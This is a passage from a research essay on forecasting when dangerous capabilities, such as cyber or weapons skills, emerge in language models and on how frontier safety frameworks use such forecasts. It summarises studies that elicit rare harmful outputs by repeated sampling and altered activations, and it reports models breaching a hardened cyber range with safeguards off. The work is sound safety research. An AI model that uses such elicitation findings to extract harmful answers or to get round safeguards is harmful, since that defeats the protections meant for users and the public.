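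These tests deliberately include a misleading shortcut, so a model that scores zero may still be able to subtract. But a safety test could fail in the same way. The swings also affected what models learned from further training. When the researchers fine-tuned different checkpoints on the same insecure computer code, some became more likely to choose harmful answers to unrelated questions, and others became slightly less likely to. A developer could therefore reach different conclusions by testing neighboring checkpoints.

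Baherwani and colleagues found no such reversals in their simpler tasks, where models that began to answer correctly kept doing so. Whether a model keeps an ability probably depends on whether it has a competing way to answer.

### Identical runs with different outcomes

Chance also affects whether and when a run acquires an ability. When Zhao and colleagues trained small models to add long numbers, the share of successful runs rose gradually with size, but results from a single run at each size could show a jump. When they followed individual random seeds across sizes, performance rose in a nearly straight line for some seeds and jumped suddenly for others.

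One change really was sudden. No network with fewer than three layers, or with only one attention head per layer, could add numbers longer than those in its training data. Once networks reached those thresholds, some runs succeeded, but most still failed until the networks were considerably larger. A lucky run can therefore have an ability at a much smaller size than a typical run needs. If a tenth of runs at some size acquire a dangerous skill, and ten developers each train one model of that size, there is a 65% chance that at least one of the models has the skill.

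The total loss does not show which runs were lucky. When Zhao and colleagues partly reset a Qwen model 80 times and retrained it, the loss on exam questions formed separate clusters, while the overall training loss formed a single smooth peak. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) describes a related result for models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. Across eight random seeds, prediction accuracy on Wikipedia text was relatively stable, but scores on many benchmarks varied greatly, even when every model received the data in the same order.

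Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained nine new versions of each of five small Pythia models for *PolyPythias*, and these make up most of Baherwani and colleagues' ten runs per size. *PolyPythias* reports that training went much the same way in all but a few outlier runs. Yet in these same models, Baherwani and colleagues found that individual abilities appeared at widely different steps or never. Ten runs is also a small sample. Even if all ten succeed, the true chance of success could be as low as 74%, at 95% confidence.

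Rarity seems to increase the variation. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the probabilities that models trained from different random seeds assign to the same tokens. The models came to agree sooner and more reliably on frequent tokens than on infrequent ones. Late in training, larger models returned to agreement faster, while the smaller ones never did.

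Some evidence suggests that the timing is more regular. When Wang and colleagues compared three runs, the loss on the tokens they examined fell at similar times in each. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* also reports that different models learn in a broadly consistent order. Perhaps the timing is regular for most tokens but irregular for abilities that require a network to learn a particular attention pattern, as in Baherwani and colleagues' experiments. It would be hard to tell which kind a dangerous skill was before any model had learned it.

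### Chance in the training data

A rare skill may also fail to appear because the dataset happens to contain too few examples of it. If examples occur independently and a dataset should contain m of them on average, the actual number follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of at least τ examples is

P = 1 − Σ e^(−m) mʲ / j!,

where the sum runs from j = 0 to τ − 1. Suppose that a network needs ten examples. With 5 expected, the chance of getting at least ten is 3%. With 10 expected it is 54%, and with 20 it is 99.5%. Quadrupling the data therefore turns a very unlikely skill into a nearly certain one.

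The more examples a network needs, the narrower this range becomes.

| Examples needed | Expected number for a 3% chance | Expected number for a 99.5% chance | Increase in data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 5.3 | 160 times |
| 10 | 5 | 20 | 4 times |
| 100 | 82 | 128 | 1.6 times |
| 800 | 748 | 875 | 1.2 times |

The last row uses the number of examples that Nam and colleagues' network needed for a parity task. With that many examples, chance variation in the data hardly matters. Their model allows for partial learning below the threshold, with a strength of 1 − √(1 − d/800) after d examples. By this formula, going from 10% to 90% of full strength takes about five times as much data, but the real network's strength rose more abruptly.

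Real examples cluster in particular documents and websites, so they are not independent. If each relevant document contains five examples, a network that needs ten examples needs two documents. Its chance of getting enough examples is then 26%, 59% or 91% when the expected total is 5, 10 or 20. Clustering therefore makes success more likely when the expected total is low and less likely when it is high. A developer who knew how to recognise the examples could remove this uncertainty by counting them after collecting the data.

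Errors in the estimated frequency matter far more. A forecaster who expects ten examples puts the chance of success at 54%. If the true frequency is a tenth of the estimate, the chance is about one in nine million, and if it is ten times the estimate, success is practically certain.

### Forecasting a probability at each scale

A forecast should give the probability that a run will have the ability at each of several scales, because a single predicted scale would hide these uncertainties. Suppose a forecaster is 90% confident that the estimate of a skill's frequency is within a factor of ten of the true value. On the earlier assumptions, a tenfold error in frequency changes the compute required by a factor of 84. If the error follows a symmetrical bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the forecast is as follows.

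| Compute, relative to the best estimate | Chance that the model has the skill |
|---|---|
| 1/100 | 4% |
| 1/10 | 20% |
| The best estimate | 50% |
| 10 times | 80% |
| 100 times | 96% |

The probability rises gradually over a ten-thousandfold range of compute, even though the skill may appear suddenly. Including the width of the transition and moderate variation in timing between runs would change the figures little, unless some runs never learn the skill at any size. Errors in the other premises would spread the figures out further.

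The forecaster also has to specify what counts as having the skill, including the test, the scoring method, the number of attempts, and whether the forecast covers only the final model or any checkpoint. The forecast should also state the data mixture and the training recipe, because changing either can move the threshold.

Test results should then shift the probabilities, but one failed test should not reduce them to zero. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that a planned run is large enough for a skill to appear, and that 70% of sufficiently large runs would produce it. If the finished model lacks the skill, the chance that the run was large enough falls to 23%. A second failure at the same scale would lower it to 8%, but developers rarely train their largest models twice.

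## Forecasting methods that do not need a skill's frequency

Much of the uncertainty in these forecasts comes from the estimate of a skill's frequency. Several other methods do without one. They examine existing models, or the early part of a training run, for signs of an ability that ordinary tests are too coarse to detect. (Trend lines across released models need no frequencies either, but they start from scores that are already above chance.)

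### Fine-tuning weaker models

A model that fails a task with only a few examples in its prompt may succeed after fine-tuning on the task. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, turned this into a forecast. They measured a model's scale by its pre-training loss, L, and assumed that accuracy stays flat until the loss falls to some value E and then rises in a straight line:

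accuracy = B + A·max(E − L, 0),

where B is the score from guessing, A is the slope and E is the point of emergence. Fine-tuning on more examples raises E, so weaker models, which have higher losses, can do the task. The shift roughly followed what the researchers call an emergence law,

E(D) = k (log D)^γ + c,

where D is the number of fine-tuning examples and k, γ and c are constants. They fine-tuned weak models on different amounts of data and fitted both equations together. Setting D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt then gave the loss at which models should gain the ability without fine-tuning.

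Snell and colleagues tested the law on OpenLLaMA, an open series of models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They fitted the law to saved stages of the smallest model, which scored at or near chance without fine-tuning, and compared the law's predictions with the larger models' results. The benchmarks were MMLU, GSM8K (school mathematics problems), CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) and CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical). All four predictions of E were within 0.1 nats of the true value.

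A test of how far ahead the method works left the more advanced stages of the small model out of the fit. The first model with the ability used 4.3 times as much compute as the models needed to predict it on MMLU, 3.9 times on GSM8K, 2.3 times on CoLA and 1.9 times on CommonsenseQA.

If loss is near 2 nats and falls as the 0.05 power of compute, an error of 0.1 nats corresponds to an almost threefold difference in compute. A prediction could therefore count as successful even if its error, measured in compute, was as large as the distance it forecast ahead, though many of the predictions were much closer than that.

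Snell and colleagues also made a forecast for APPS, a set of hard programming problems. Meta's largest LLaMA 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16% of them. Using the emergence law, they predicted emergence at about 325 billion parameters, with a 90% interval from 250 to 500 billion. They could not check this without a larger model trained on the same data.

Nobody knows why fine-tuning shifts the point of emergence. It might speed up the learning of a new skill or bring out one the model already has in a weak form. Snell and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning may help less with tasks that combine many skills, such as those of an AI agent, and most dangerous capabilities require combining many skills.

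### Giving weaker models hints

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, left the models unchanged and made the test easier. A hint can be the first part of a worked solution, or the whole solution with some of its words hidden. In a third version, a stronger model that has seen the solution helps to choose each token, and the hint level, H, sets how much influence it has. At H = 0, the weaker model works alone.

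Accuracy rose smoothly with the hint level, even in models that scored near zero without hints, and a larger hint had much the same effect as a larger model. The researchers therefore fitted a single S-curve to both:

accuracy = σ(β₁ log₁₀ C + β₂H + β₃),

where σ is the S-curve, C is training compute and the βs are constants. (The full version adds constants for the lowest and highest scores.) One unit of hint is worth β₂/β₁ tenfold increases in compute. To forecast the unaided score of a larger model, they set H to zero and C to that model's compute.

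They tried this on Marin's Delphi series, whose final loss Marin had predicted to within 0.2%. Accuracy on GSM8K was much harder to predict. The largest model, trained with 10²³ operations, solved 25.9% of the problems, while every model below 10²² operations scored 2% or less. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the accuracy of models of up to 10²⁰ operations predicted a score 13 percentage points too low for the largest model. Fitting it to models of up to 10²² operations reduced the error only to 12 points. With hints from a stronger model, the forecast from models of up to 10²⁰ operations, a thousandth of the largest model's compute, was within 3 points.

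This result depended on repeated training runs. When the researchers averaged three runs with different random seeds at each size below the largest, the average error over nine forecasts was 3.3 points, compared with 10.2 points for one run at each size. Few developers train three copies of every model in a series, though the smaller ones are fairly cheap to train.

The main comparisons also left out any series in which no model could do the task unaided, on the grounds that forecasting a zero is trivial. The published tests therefore provide little evidence about false alarms. False alarms matter for safety because a method that predicts dangerous abilities that never arrive would soon lose credibility.

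The hint has to reveal differences between models that all score zero. As a check, van Adrichem and colleagues tried replacing a model's answer with the right one some of the time. Accuracy rose with the hint level, but it rose equally for every model that had scored zero, so the forecasts were useless. A partial solution works better because a more capable model can do more with it, but someone must have already solved the problem. For finding software flaws, hints could come from published analyses of known flaws, but the researchers have not tried the method on dangerous capabilities.

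*Before They Can Solve* (NVIDIA, 2026) presents a related method that uses records of successful work by coding agents to evaluate models that have had only pre-training. Many such models cannot issue the commands needed to finish a programming task, so testing them directly reveals little. Across ten pairs of models, scores based on these records closely matched how the fine-tuned versions later ranked at fixing real software bugs. The method helps a developer choose which model to train further, but it does not predict the scale at which an ability appears.

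### Counting very rare successes

*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) measured success rates too small for an ordinary test to detect, using a procedure called PassUntil. The model attempts each problem repeatedly, and an automatic checker grades every attempt. Sampling stops after r successes, usually one or two, or after a limit such as 100,000 attempts. If the r successes take K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K.

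To extrapolate these rates, Hu and colleagues assumed that the loss on each token of a right answer falls to zero as a power law in the number of parameters, N. Multiplying the token probabilities together gives

P = exp(−cN^−a),

where P is the chance of producing the whole answer and c and a are constants. A graph of log(−log P) against log N is then a straight line, which a forecaster can extend from small models to a larger one.

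Hu and colleagues trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters and predicted the performance of the largest model in each series from the smaller ones. They emphasise their result for the first series on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, where they predicted a success rate of 5.987% and the true rate was 5.990%. Their other predictions with the same method were 1.7%, 2.9% and 19% too high. The largest model had 1.6 times as many parameters as the next largest and used about 2.6 times the compute, so they extrapolated over a short range.

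Some abilities improved faster than the law predicts. On five of eight tasks that required models to follow unusual patterns in a prompt, the line curved towards faster improvement as models grew. On the other three, at least one of the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts. Hu and colleagues proved that a series of steps cannot explain the acceleration if each step follows the law, because the hardest step increasingly limits success on the whole task. (Success on a long task can still rise steeply on an ordinary graph, as with the ten-step attack.) Hu and colleagues suggest that a network may have several ways to solve a problem, and that a faster-improving one eventually takes over. They fitted curves based on this idea but did not use them to make predictions. If they are right, a forecast based on the early successes of small models could greatly underestimate how often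 large ones will succeed.

The method also assumes that the probability of the right answer rises before the ability becomes useful, which is plausible for tasks that draw on many quanta. If a task depended on one quantum that no small model had learned, the small models' success rate would stay flat and there would be no trend to extend. The method can also require too many attempts. In the earlier example, the weakest model completes the ten-step attack once in ten million attempts, which is a hundred times PassUntil's usual limit.

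Repeated sampling can also predict what persistent users could get from an existing model with many more attempts. If the chance of success on one attempt is p, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, estimated how p varies across a set of problems by fitting a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. They also made more of their attempts on the hardest problems, which matter most when k is large. Their predictions were generally more accurate than those from extending a straight line on logarithmic axes. Van Adrichem and colleagues instead used the number of attempts as a hint level to forecast larger models. Their forecasts were usually better than those from an ordinary scaling law but worse than those using partial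 solutions.

### Watching for a precursor inside the network

A developer can also look for a part of the network that an ability requires and that forms first. The best-understood case is induction, the ability to continue a sequence by copying what followed the same tokens earlier. For example, after A B C A B, the model predicts C. The model uses two attention heads, components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. A previous-token head labels each token with the one before it. An induction head then finds the token labelled B, which is C, and copies it.

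Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small two-layer models, differing only in their random seeds, on an artificial language with many repetitions. Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The time at which the previous-token head formed predicted the order in which the models acquired induction, with a rank correlation of 0.977. It gave a median warning of 975 steps, or about 15% of the time to emergence. A rule based on the training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave a median warning of only 50 steps.

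Howe then committed in advance to a forecast that induction would appear 825 to 1,125 steps after the previous-token head. This was right for all ten runs of a wider model and for nine of ten runs on a different artificial language. The forecast did not hold when Howe halved the learning rate or the number of examples per step, because either change more than doubled the gap. However, the ratio between the two steps stayed fairly constant. Across 80 runs, induction typically appeared at about 1.19 times the step at which the previous-token head appeared, and a range based on this ratio covered all five runs at a new learning rate. Nam and colleagues' equation also implies a constant ratio.

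A warning sign is useful only if it does not appear when the ability is not going to develop. Howe trained ten models on the first language with the repetitions removed, so that learning induction had no benefit, and the previous-token head never formed. In a second, "trap" language, the previous token was useful even without induction because it changed which token was likely to come next. The head formed in all ten runs that could not learn induction, giving a false alarm in each. Ordinary text is more like the trap language, since knowing the previous word is almost always useful.

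Requiring both the head and an early trace of copying behaviour at once removed the false alarms. On the trap language, this combined signal appeared a median of 1,900 steps before induction. But it requires some measurable sign of the ability itself, which a test for a rare and difficult skill might not detect.

The method works only for abilities with a known precursor. Researchers found the previous-token head by analysing models that could already do induction, and nobody has a similar account of how a network finds a software flaw or recognises that it is being tested. Researchers also cannot analyse a future model in advance, and it may not use the component they found in an earlier one. Predicting learning curves from a model's internal activity has the same problem. Choosing the warning level and checking for false alarms also require many more training runs, including some in which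 the ability cannot form. This is impractical for the largest models.

Other evidence suggests that precursors are sometimes visible in real language models. Howe found the same order in Pythia and in two generations of OLMo models. In the second generation, the previous-token head was present after 1 billion training tokens and induction was not. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that nearly all such early-warning evidence is retrospective, because researchers knew when the ability had appeared before they looked for signs of it. Some internal changes may also come too late to give warning. Baherwani and colleagues found that abilities in Pythia emerged at the same time as the attention patterns they require.

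### Forecasting rare outputs of an existing model

A model that refuses a dangerous request in testing may still comply once in a hundred million conversations. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate such risks from far fewer queries. For each query, they calculate its elicitation probability, p, the chance that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour. Although p can be too small to observe directly, they can compute it for a specific wording of the response from the probabilities the model gives each token.

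Most of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest p. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics used for rare events such as floods, describes how the largest values in a sample grow with its size. Jones and colleagues convert each probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and assume that among the highest scores

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores and extend the line to rarer queries.

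Under this assumption, every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p for the riskiest query by the same factor. If the riskiest query in 100 has a p of 10⁻⁸ and the riskiest in 1,000 has a p of 10⁻⁶, then −ln p has fallen by a quarter. Reducing it by another quarter gives a p of 10^−4.5, or about one in 32,000, for the riskiest query in 10,000. Repeating the reduction gives about one in 2,400 for the riskiest in 100,000.

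Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances to forecast how risky the riskiest query would be among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The method relies on users sending the same kinds of queries as the evaluation contained.

That assumption can fail badly. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic to forecast the chance that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. They show that this happens whenever real use includes a risky kind of query that is too rare to appear in the evaluation, because the line is then fitted only to the other kinds.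 It also happens if the highest risks grow faster than a straight line. Fine-tuning the models to make the forecast accurate reduced its squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main experiments.

Measuring p takes many samples if many different wordings would count as harmful. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) alter the model's internal activity so that it produces harmful responses more often. They then weight each harmful response by how likely the original model was to produce it, divided by how likely the altered model was. This technique, importance sampling, needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing. Tests with few samples can miss harmful responses. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked once, but to 74% of them at least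 once in 10,000 attempts. Rephrasing a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

Estimates for the rarest outputs remain unreliable. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) compares several methods and reports that one overestimated probabilities most for the rarest events, while others sometimes estimated a probability of zero.

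None of this predicts when a model will first learn a skill. The mathematics closely resembles that of PassUntil, since in both cases −ln p falls as a power law. But Hu and colleagues vary model size, while Jones and colleagues keep the model fixed and vary the number of queries. A developer can't learn from more queries whether a model with ten times the compute will have a skill that the current model lacks. If harmful responses are extremely rare, the model may refuse reliably or it may not know the answer, and a larger training run would be the main concern only in the second case.

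### How the methods compare

| Method | What it needs | How far ahead researchers have tested it | Does it work while measured ability is zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill frequency | The skill's frequency and difficulty, and a reference skill | Artificial tasks up to 13 times rarer than the most common one; no dangerous skill | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | Training examples for the task and several weaker models | 1.9 to 4.3 times the compute | Yes, if fine-tuning raises the score |
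| Hints | Worked solutions, a series of models and sometimes a stronger model | 1,000 times the compute, on school mathematics | Yes, if hints raise the score |
| Repeated sampling | An automatic checker and a series of models | About 2.6 times the compute | Only if some attempts succeed |
| Internal precursor | A known precursor and runs that lack the ability | About 15% of the time to emergence, within one run | Yes, but avoiding false alarms may require a trace of the ability |
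| Extreme values | A risk score for each query, and representative queries | Up to 1,000 times as many queries to the same model | Yes, if the model gives the behaviour a measurable probability |

Most of the successes in the table involve standard tests or artificial tasks. The range for hints is wide, but it comes from one series of models and one kind of problem. For a dangerous skill, fine-tuning and hints both require someone to collect good demonstrations, and fine-tuning also creates a model that is better at the skill. A frequency-based forecast avoids both problems and could be made before any model is trained, but its accuracy on real skills is unknown.

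### What a frequency could add

Frequencies could help adapt a fine-tuning forecast to new training data. Snell and colleagues compared OpenLLaMA with a second version that differed only in its training text. At the same loss on a shared sample of web text, the second version did better on MMLU and CommonsenseQA. The emergence law correctly predicted that the second version would gain the ability on MMLU before the first did. Under skill-frequency models, a likely explanation is that its training text contained more uses of the relevant skills, and someone with both datasets could check this by counting. If so, a developer could adjust the forecast for a new data mixture before training any models on it.

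Forecasts based on hints and repeated sampling can go wrong when small models improve for a while by learning common skills, then stall because the task also needs a rare one. A forecaster could use an estimate of the rarest skill's frequency to avoid extending the early trend too far. Frequencies could also help forecasters choose a precursor to look for. If a capability needs two equally hard skills and one is useful twice as often, that one should form in about half the time, so it could serve as an early warning.

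Extreme-value forecasts would gain the least from skill frequencies in training data, because they depend on how often users send each kind of query, and records of real use measure that better than training text does. The training text might still help identify dangerous topics that a model has probably learned about but that the evaluation leaves out.

Counting how often skills occur takes much less compute than training models, so a developer could use frequencies to decide which abilities are worth testing with the more compute-intensive methods. Suppose the current model lacks a skill that is estimated to need four times as much compute. If the forecaster is 90% confident that the frequency is right to within a factor of ten, the next model, with four times the compute, has about a 28% chance of acquiring the skill. The emergence law worked up to about a fourfold increase in compute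 on MMLU and GSM8K, so a fine-tuning experiment might narrow that estimate before the next training run begins.

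## What such forecasts could do for capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards, such as better protection of the model's weights against theft. Developers need forecasts because some of these safeguards may take longer to build than the model takes to train. A developer that first learns of a capability by testing the finished model may not have the safeguards ready, and would then have to hold the model back or release it with weaker protection than its policy requires.

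### What the frameworks ask developers to predict

Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, and most of these frameworks remain voluntary. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, sets four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it gives significant help to people with basic technical training, and the higher one if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. The third covers models that could plausibly carry out disastrous sabotage inside the organisations that rely on them, and the fourth covers models that automate research, especially AI research.

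Earlier versions of the policy were stricter about what would happen at a threshold. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Under version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic could release a model without upgrading its safeguards if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. This required judging how far the model was from a capability it lacked, which is what a frequency forecast tries to measure. The current version has no fixed safety levels, and Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

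Only the threshold for automated research explicitly allows for a forecast. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all its research staff at a competitive cost, or if it can "observe or expect" AI progress at double the earlier rate and automation is a plausible cause. In November 2026 it declared the threshold met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had based this decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The day before, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this uncertain.

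Outsiders thought the change might have come sooner. METR, a research group that measures what AI models can do, had access to internal data and considered it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Cotra read the evidence the same way in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that much of it was open to several interpretations. We can't expect to forecast the month in which a model will cross a threshold when people with this much access can't agree on whether one already has.

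Skill frequencies would help little with that threshold, which concerns the pace of progress across many abilities. They seem better suited to the higher weapons threshold, because expertise that only a few hundred specialists have is probably rare in text too, and one scarce component skill could determine when a model reaches it.

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before release for models that reach its High capability level, and during development as well for models that reach its Critical level. A test of the finished model would therefore come too late for the Critical level. Google DeepMind revised its Frontier Safety Framework in 2025 to rely on early-warning evaluations. Each has an alert level set low enough to show that a model might reach a critical capability before the next round of tests. To set that level, the developer has to estimate how much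 an ability could improve between rounds, so the alert is most likely to fail when an ability improves suddenly.

Developers who sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, must define tiers of risk and estimate when they expect to have a model above the highest tier that their existing models have reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions and uncertainties. A skill-frequency forecast that gives a probability at each scale would nearly meet this requirement, but the developer would still have to convert scale into dates. The Code also lists reviews of training data, such as checks for data poisoning, as a source of evidence about risk. These reviews could naturally be extended to count demonstrations of a dangerous skill.

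### A cyber test that fell between two releases

Official assessments give little reason to expect precise forecasts. Bengio and colleagues write that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably, and that progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among the limitations of its assessment that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale".

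One example came in December 2026 from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models. AISI builds cyber ranges, simulated computer networks for models to attack. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range that represents a small, weakly defended company network. AISI's hardest range so far has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded on this range, while two later OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every completed run without human help. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports 12 successes out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, whose twelfth run stopped because of an unrelated infrastructure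 problem.

The conditions favoured the attacker in some respects. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. The results therefore don't show what a member of the public could do with these models, or how the models would fare against an alert security team. But the models found routes that the designers had not built into the network, and the median cost of a run with GPT-6.2 Astra was only $168. AISI considers the result consistent with OpenAI's decision to rate both models Critical for cyber capability.

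Shanklin (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, reports that the institute had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer". This was an informal forecast by specialists who had designed the test, and it was wrong within months.

The case is weak evidence for skill-frequency models. An ability went from absent to reliable between releases, but a score that counts only complete attacks can jump without any sudden change in the model, as in the earlier example of the ten-step attack. The true success rate may also have changed less than the observed rate. Twelve successes out of twelve are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%, at 95% confidence. If GPT-5.6 Sol also had twelve runs, its true rate could be as high as 22%.

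A proper test of a frequency model would need much more information. OpenAI has not published the compute or data used for the three models, so outsiders cannot tell how far apart they are in scale. The later models may also have had more reinforcement learning on security tasks, which would change how often the relevant skills earned reward. Most importantly, nobody estimated the frequency of a limiting skill and predicted beforehand which model would acquire it. Researchers would learn more by testing the component skills separately in all three models. If most skills improved gradually but one went from absent to present, they could ask whether that skill's frequency explains when it appeared.

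### Forecasting from trends across models

Most forecasters of dangerous capabilities now extend trends across released models instead. The best-known trend is in METR's time horizon. METR gives each model a large set of tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates how long each task would take a skilled person. It then fits a curve to the model's chance of success as tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which this curve crosses 50%. The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, not how long the model can work unattended.

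The longest time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that it has recently doubled about every 3.6 months. The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks by November 2026.

Such trends can give useful forecasts, though forecasters have struggled to tell when the pace is changing. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a January 2026 forecast of a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year, with a 60% interval from 15 to 40 hours. By March, a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative. The 27 hours measured in November is close to the original median, but the comparison is rough because the tasks changed.

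The trend's growth rate is more certain than the horizon at any point on it. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, an error of that size shifts a forecast date by only about four months. The data are especially weak for long tasks. In January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. Equal multiples of the horizon may also not be equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes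 to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

A time horizon is poorly suited to tracking a single rare skill, mainly because it averages over many abilities, just as the total loss does. Fithian's analysis covered 228 tasks. If one of those tasks needed a skill that no model had, the first model to acquire it would gain at most 0.4 percentage points in overall success rate, which would hardly affect the trend.

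The horizon also doesn't show how much a model's success varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knew only the trend could not have predicted which tasks fell into which group. A frequency estimate might help by identifying tasks that need something rare in the training data and are therefore likely to lag behind the trend.

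### Turning compute into years

To compare a frequency forecast with a trend, or to meet the EU Code's requirement, a forecaster has to express its uncertainty in years. A tenfold error in a skill's frequency changes the predicted compute by a factor of 84. If compute grows by a factor of g each year, that error amounts to

ln 84 / ln g

years, so the answer depends on how fast developers scale up. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated that the compute used to train the largest models grew four to five times a year between 2010 and 2024. Anthropic illustrates its definition of doubled progress with slower growth in compute, threefold a year, together with a threefold annual improvement in algorithms. Multiplying the two gives a ninefold annual increase in "effective" compute, meaning the compute that would have produced the same progress with the old algorithms. Progress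 at double that rate would be an 81-fold increase each year.

The last column of the table is for a skill that the current model lacks. The best estimate is that this skill will appear at 27 times the compute. The column assumes the same spread of errors as before, with 90% confidence that the estimate is within a factor of 84 of the true value.

| Growth per year | An 84-fold error in compute | Best estimate of the wait | Chance that the skill appears within a year |
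|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times (compute alone, Anthropic's illustration) | 4.0 years | 3.0 years | 11% |
| 4.5 times (compute alone, Epoch AI's estimate) | 2.9 years | 2.2 years | 16% |
| 9 times (compute and algorithms) | 2.0 years | 1.5 years | 26% |
| 81 times (doubled progress) | 1.0 year | 9 months | 62% |

The forecast can be too early or too late, so the full range from earliest to latest is twice the figure in the second column, or eight years at threefold growth.

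Researchers could reasonably disagree about which row applies. Better algorithms shorten the wait only if they help with the skill being forecast, and they may not help equally with common and rare skills. On the other hand, progress may have sped up. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports METR's assessment that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. If ninefold growth fairly describes the earlier period, the last row may now be the most realistic.

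Faster growth in compute makes the forecast's error in time smaller, but it shortens the wait in the same proportion. Safeguards still take time to build, so the forecast is no more useful. A new filter on users' requests might take a few months. Protecting weights against well-resourced attackers probably takes longer, and Anthropic plans "moonshot" security research for its automated-research threshold. Suppose a safeguard takes a year. With ninefold growth, a developer who started a year before the best-estimate date would have about an even chance of being too late. To be 95% sure of finishing in time, the developer would have to start three years before that date.

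To predict the date to within six months, a forecaster would need to estimate the skill's frequency to within a factor of 1.3 at threefold growth, or 1.8 at ninefold growth, even if everything else in the model were exact. The two most inclusive counts of cybersecurity text differ by a factor of almost six. Frequency forecasts are therefore too imprecise for scheduling a safeguard, but they could justify starting early on one that takes years, since a one-in-four chance of needing it within a year is a good reason to begin.

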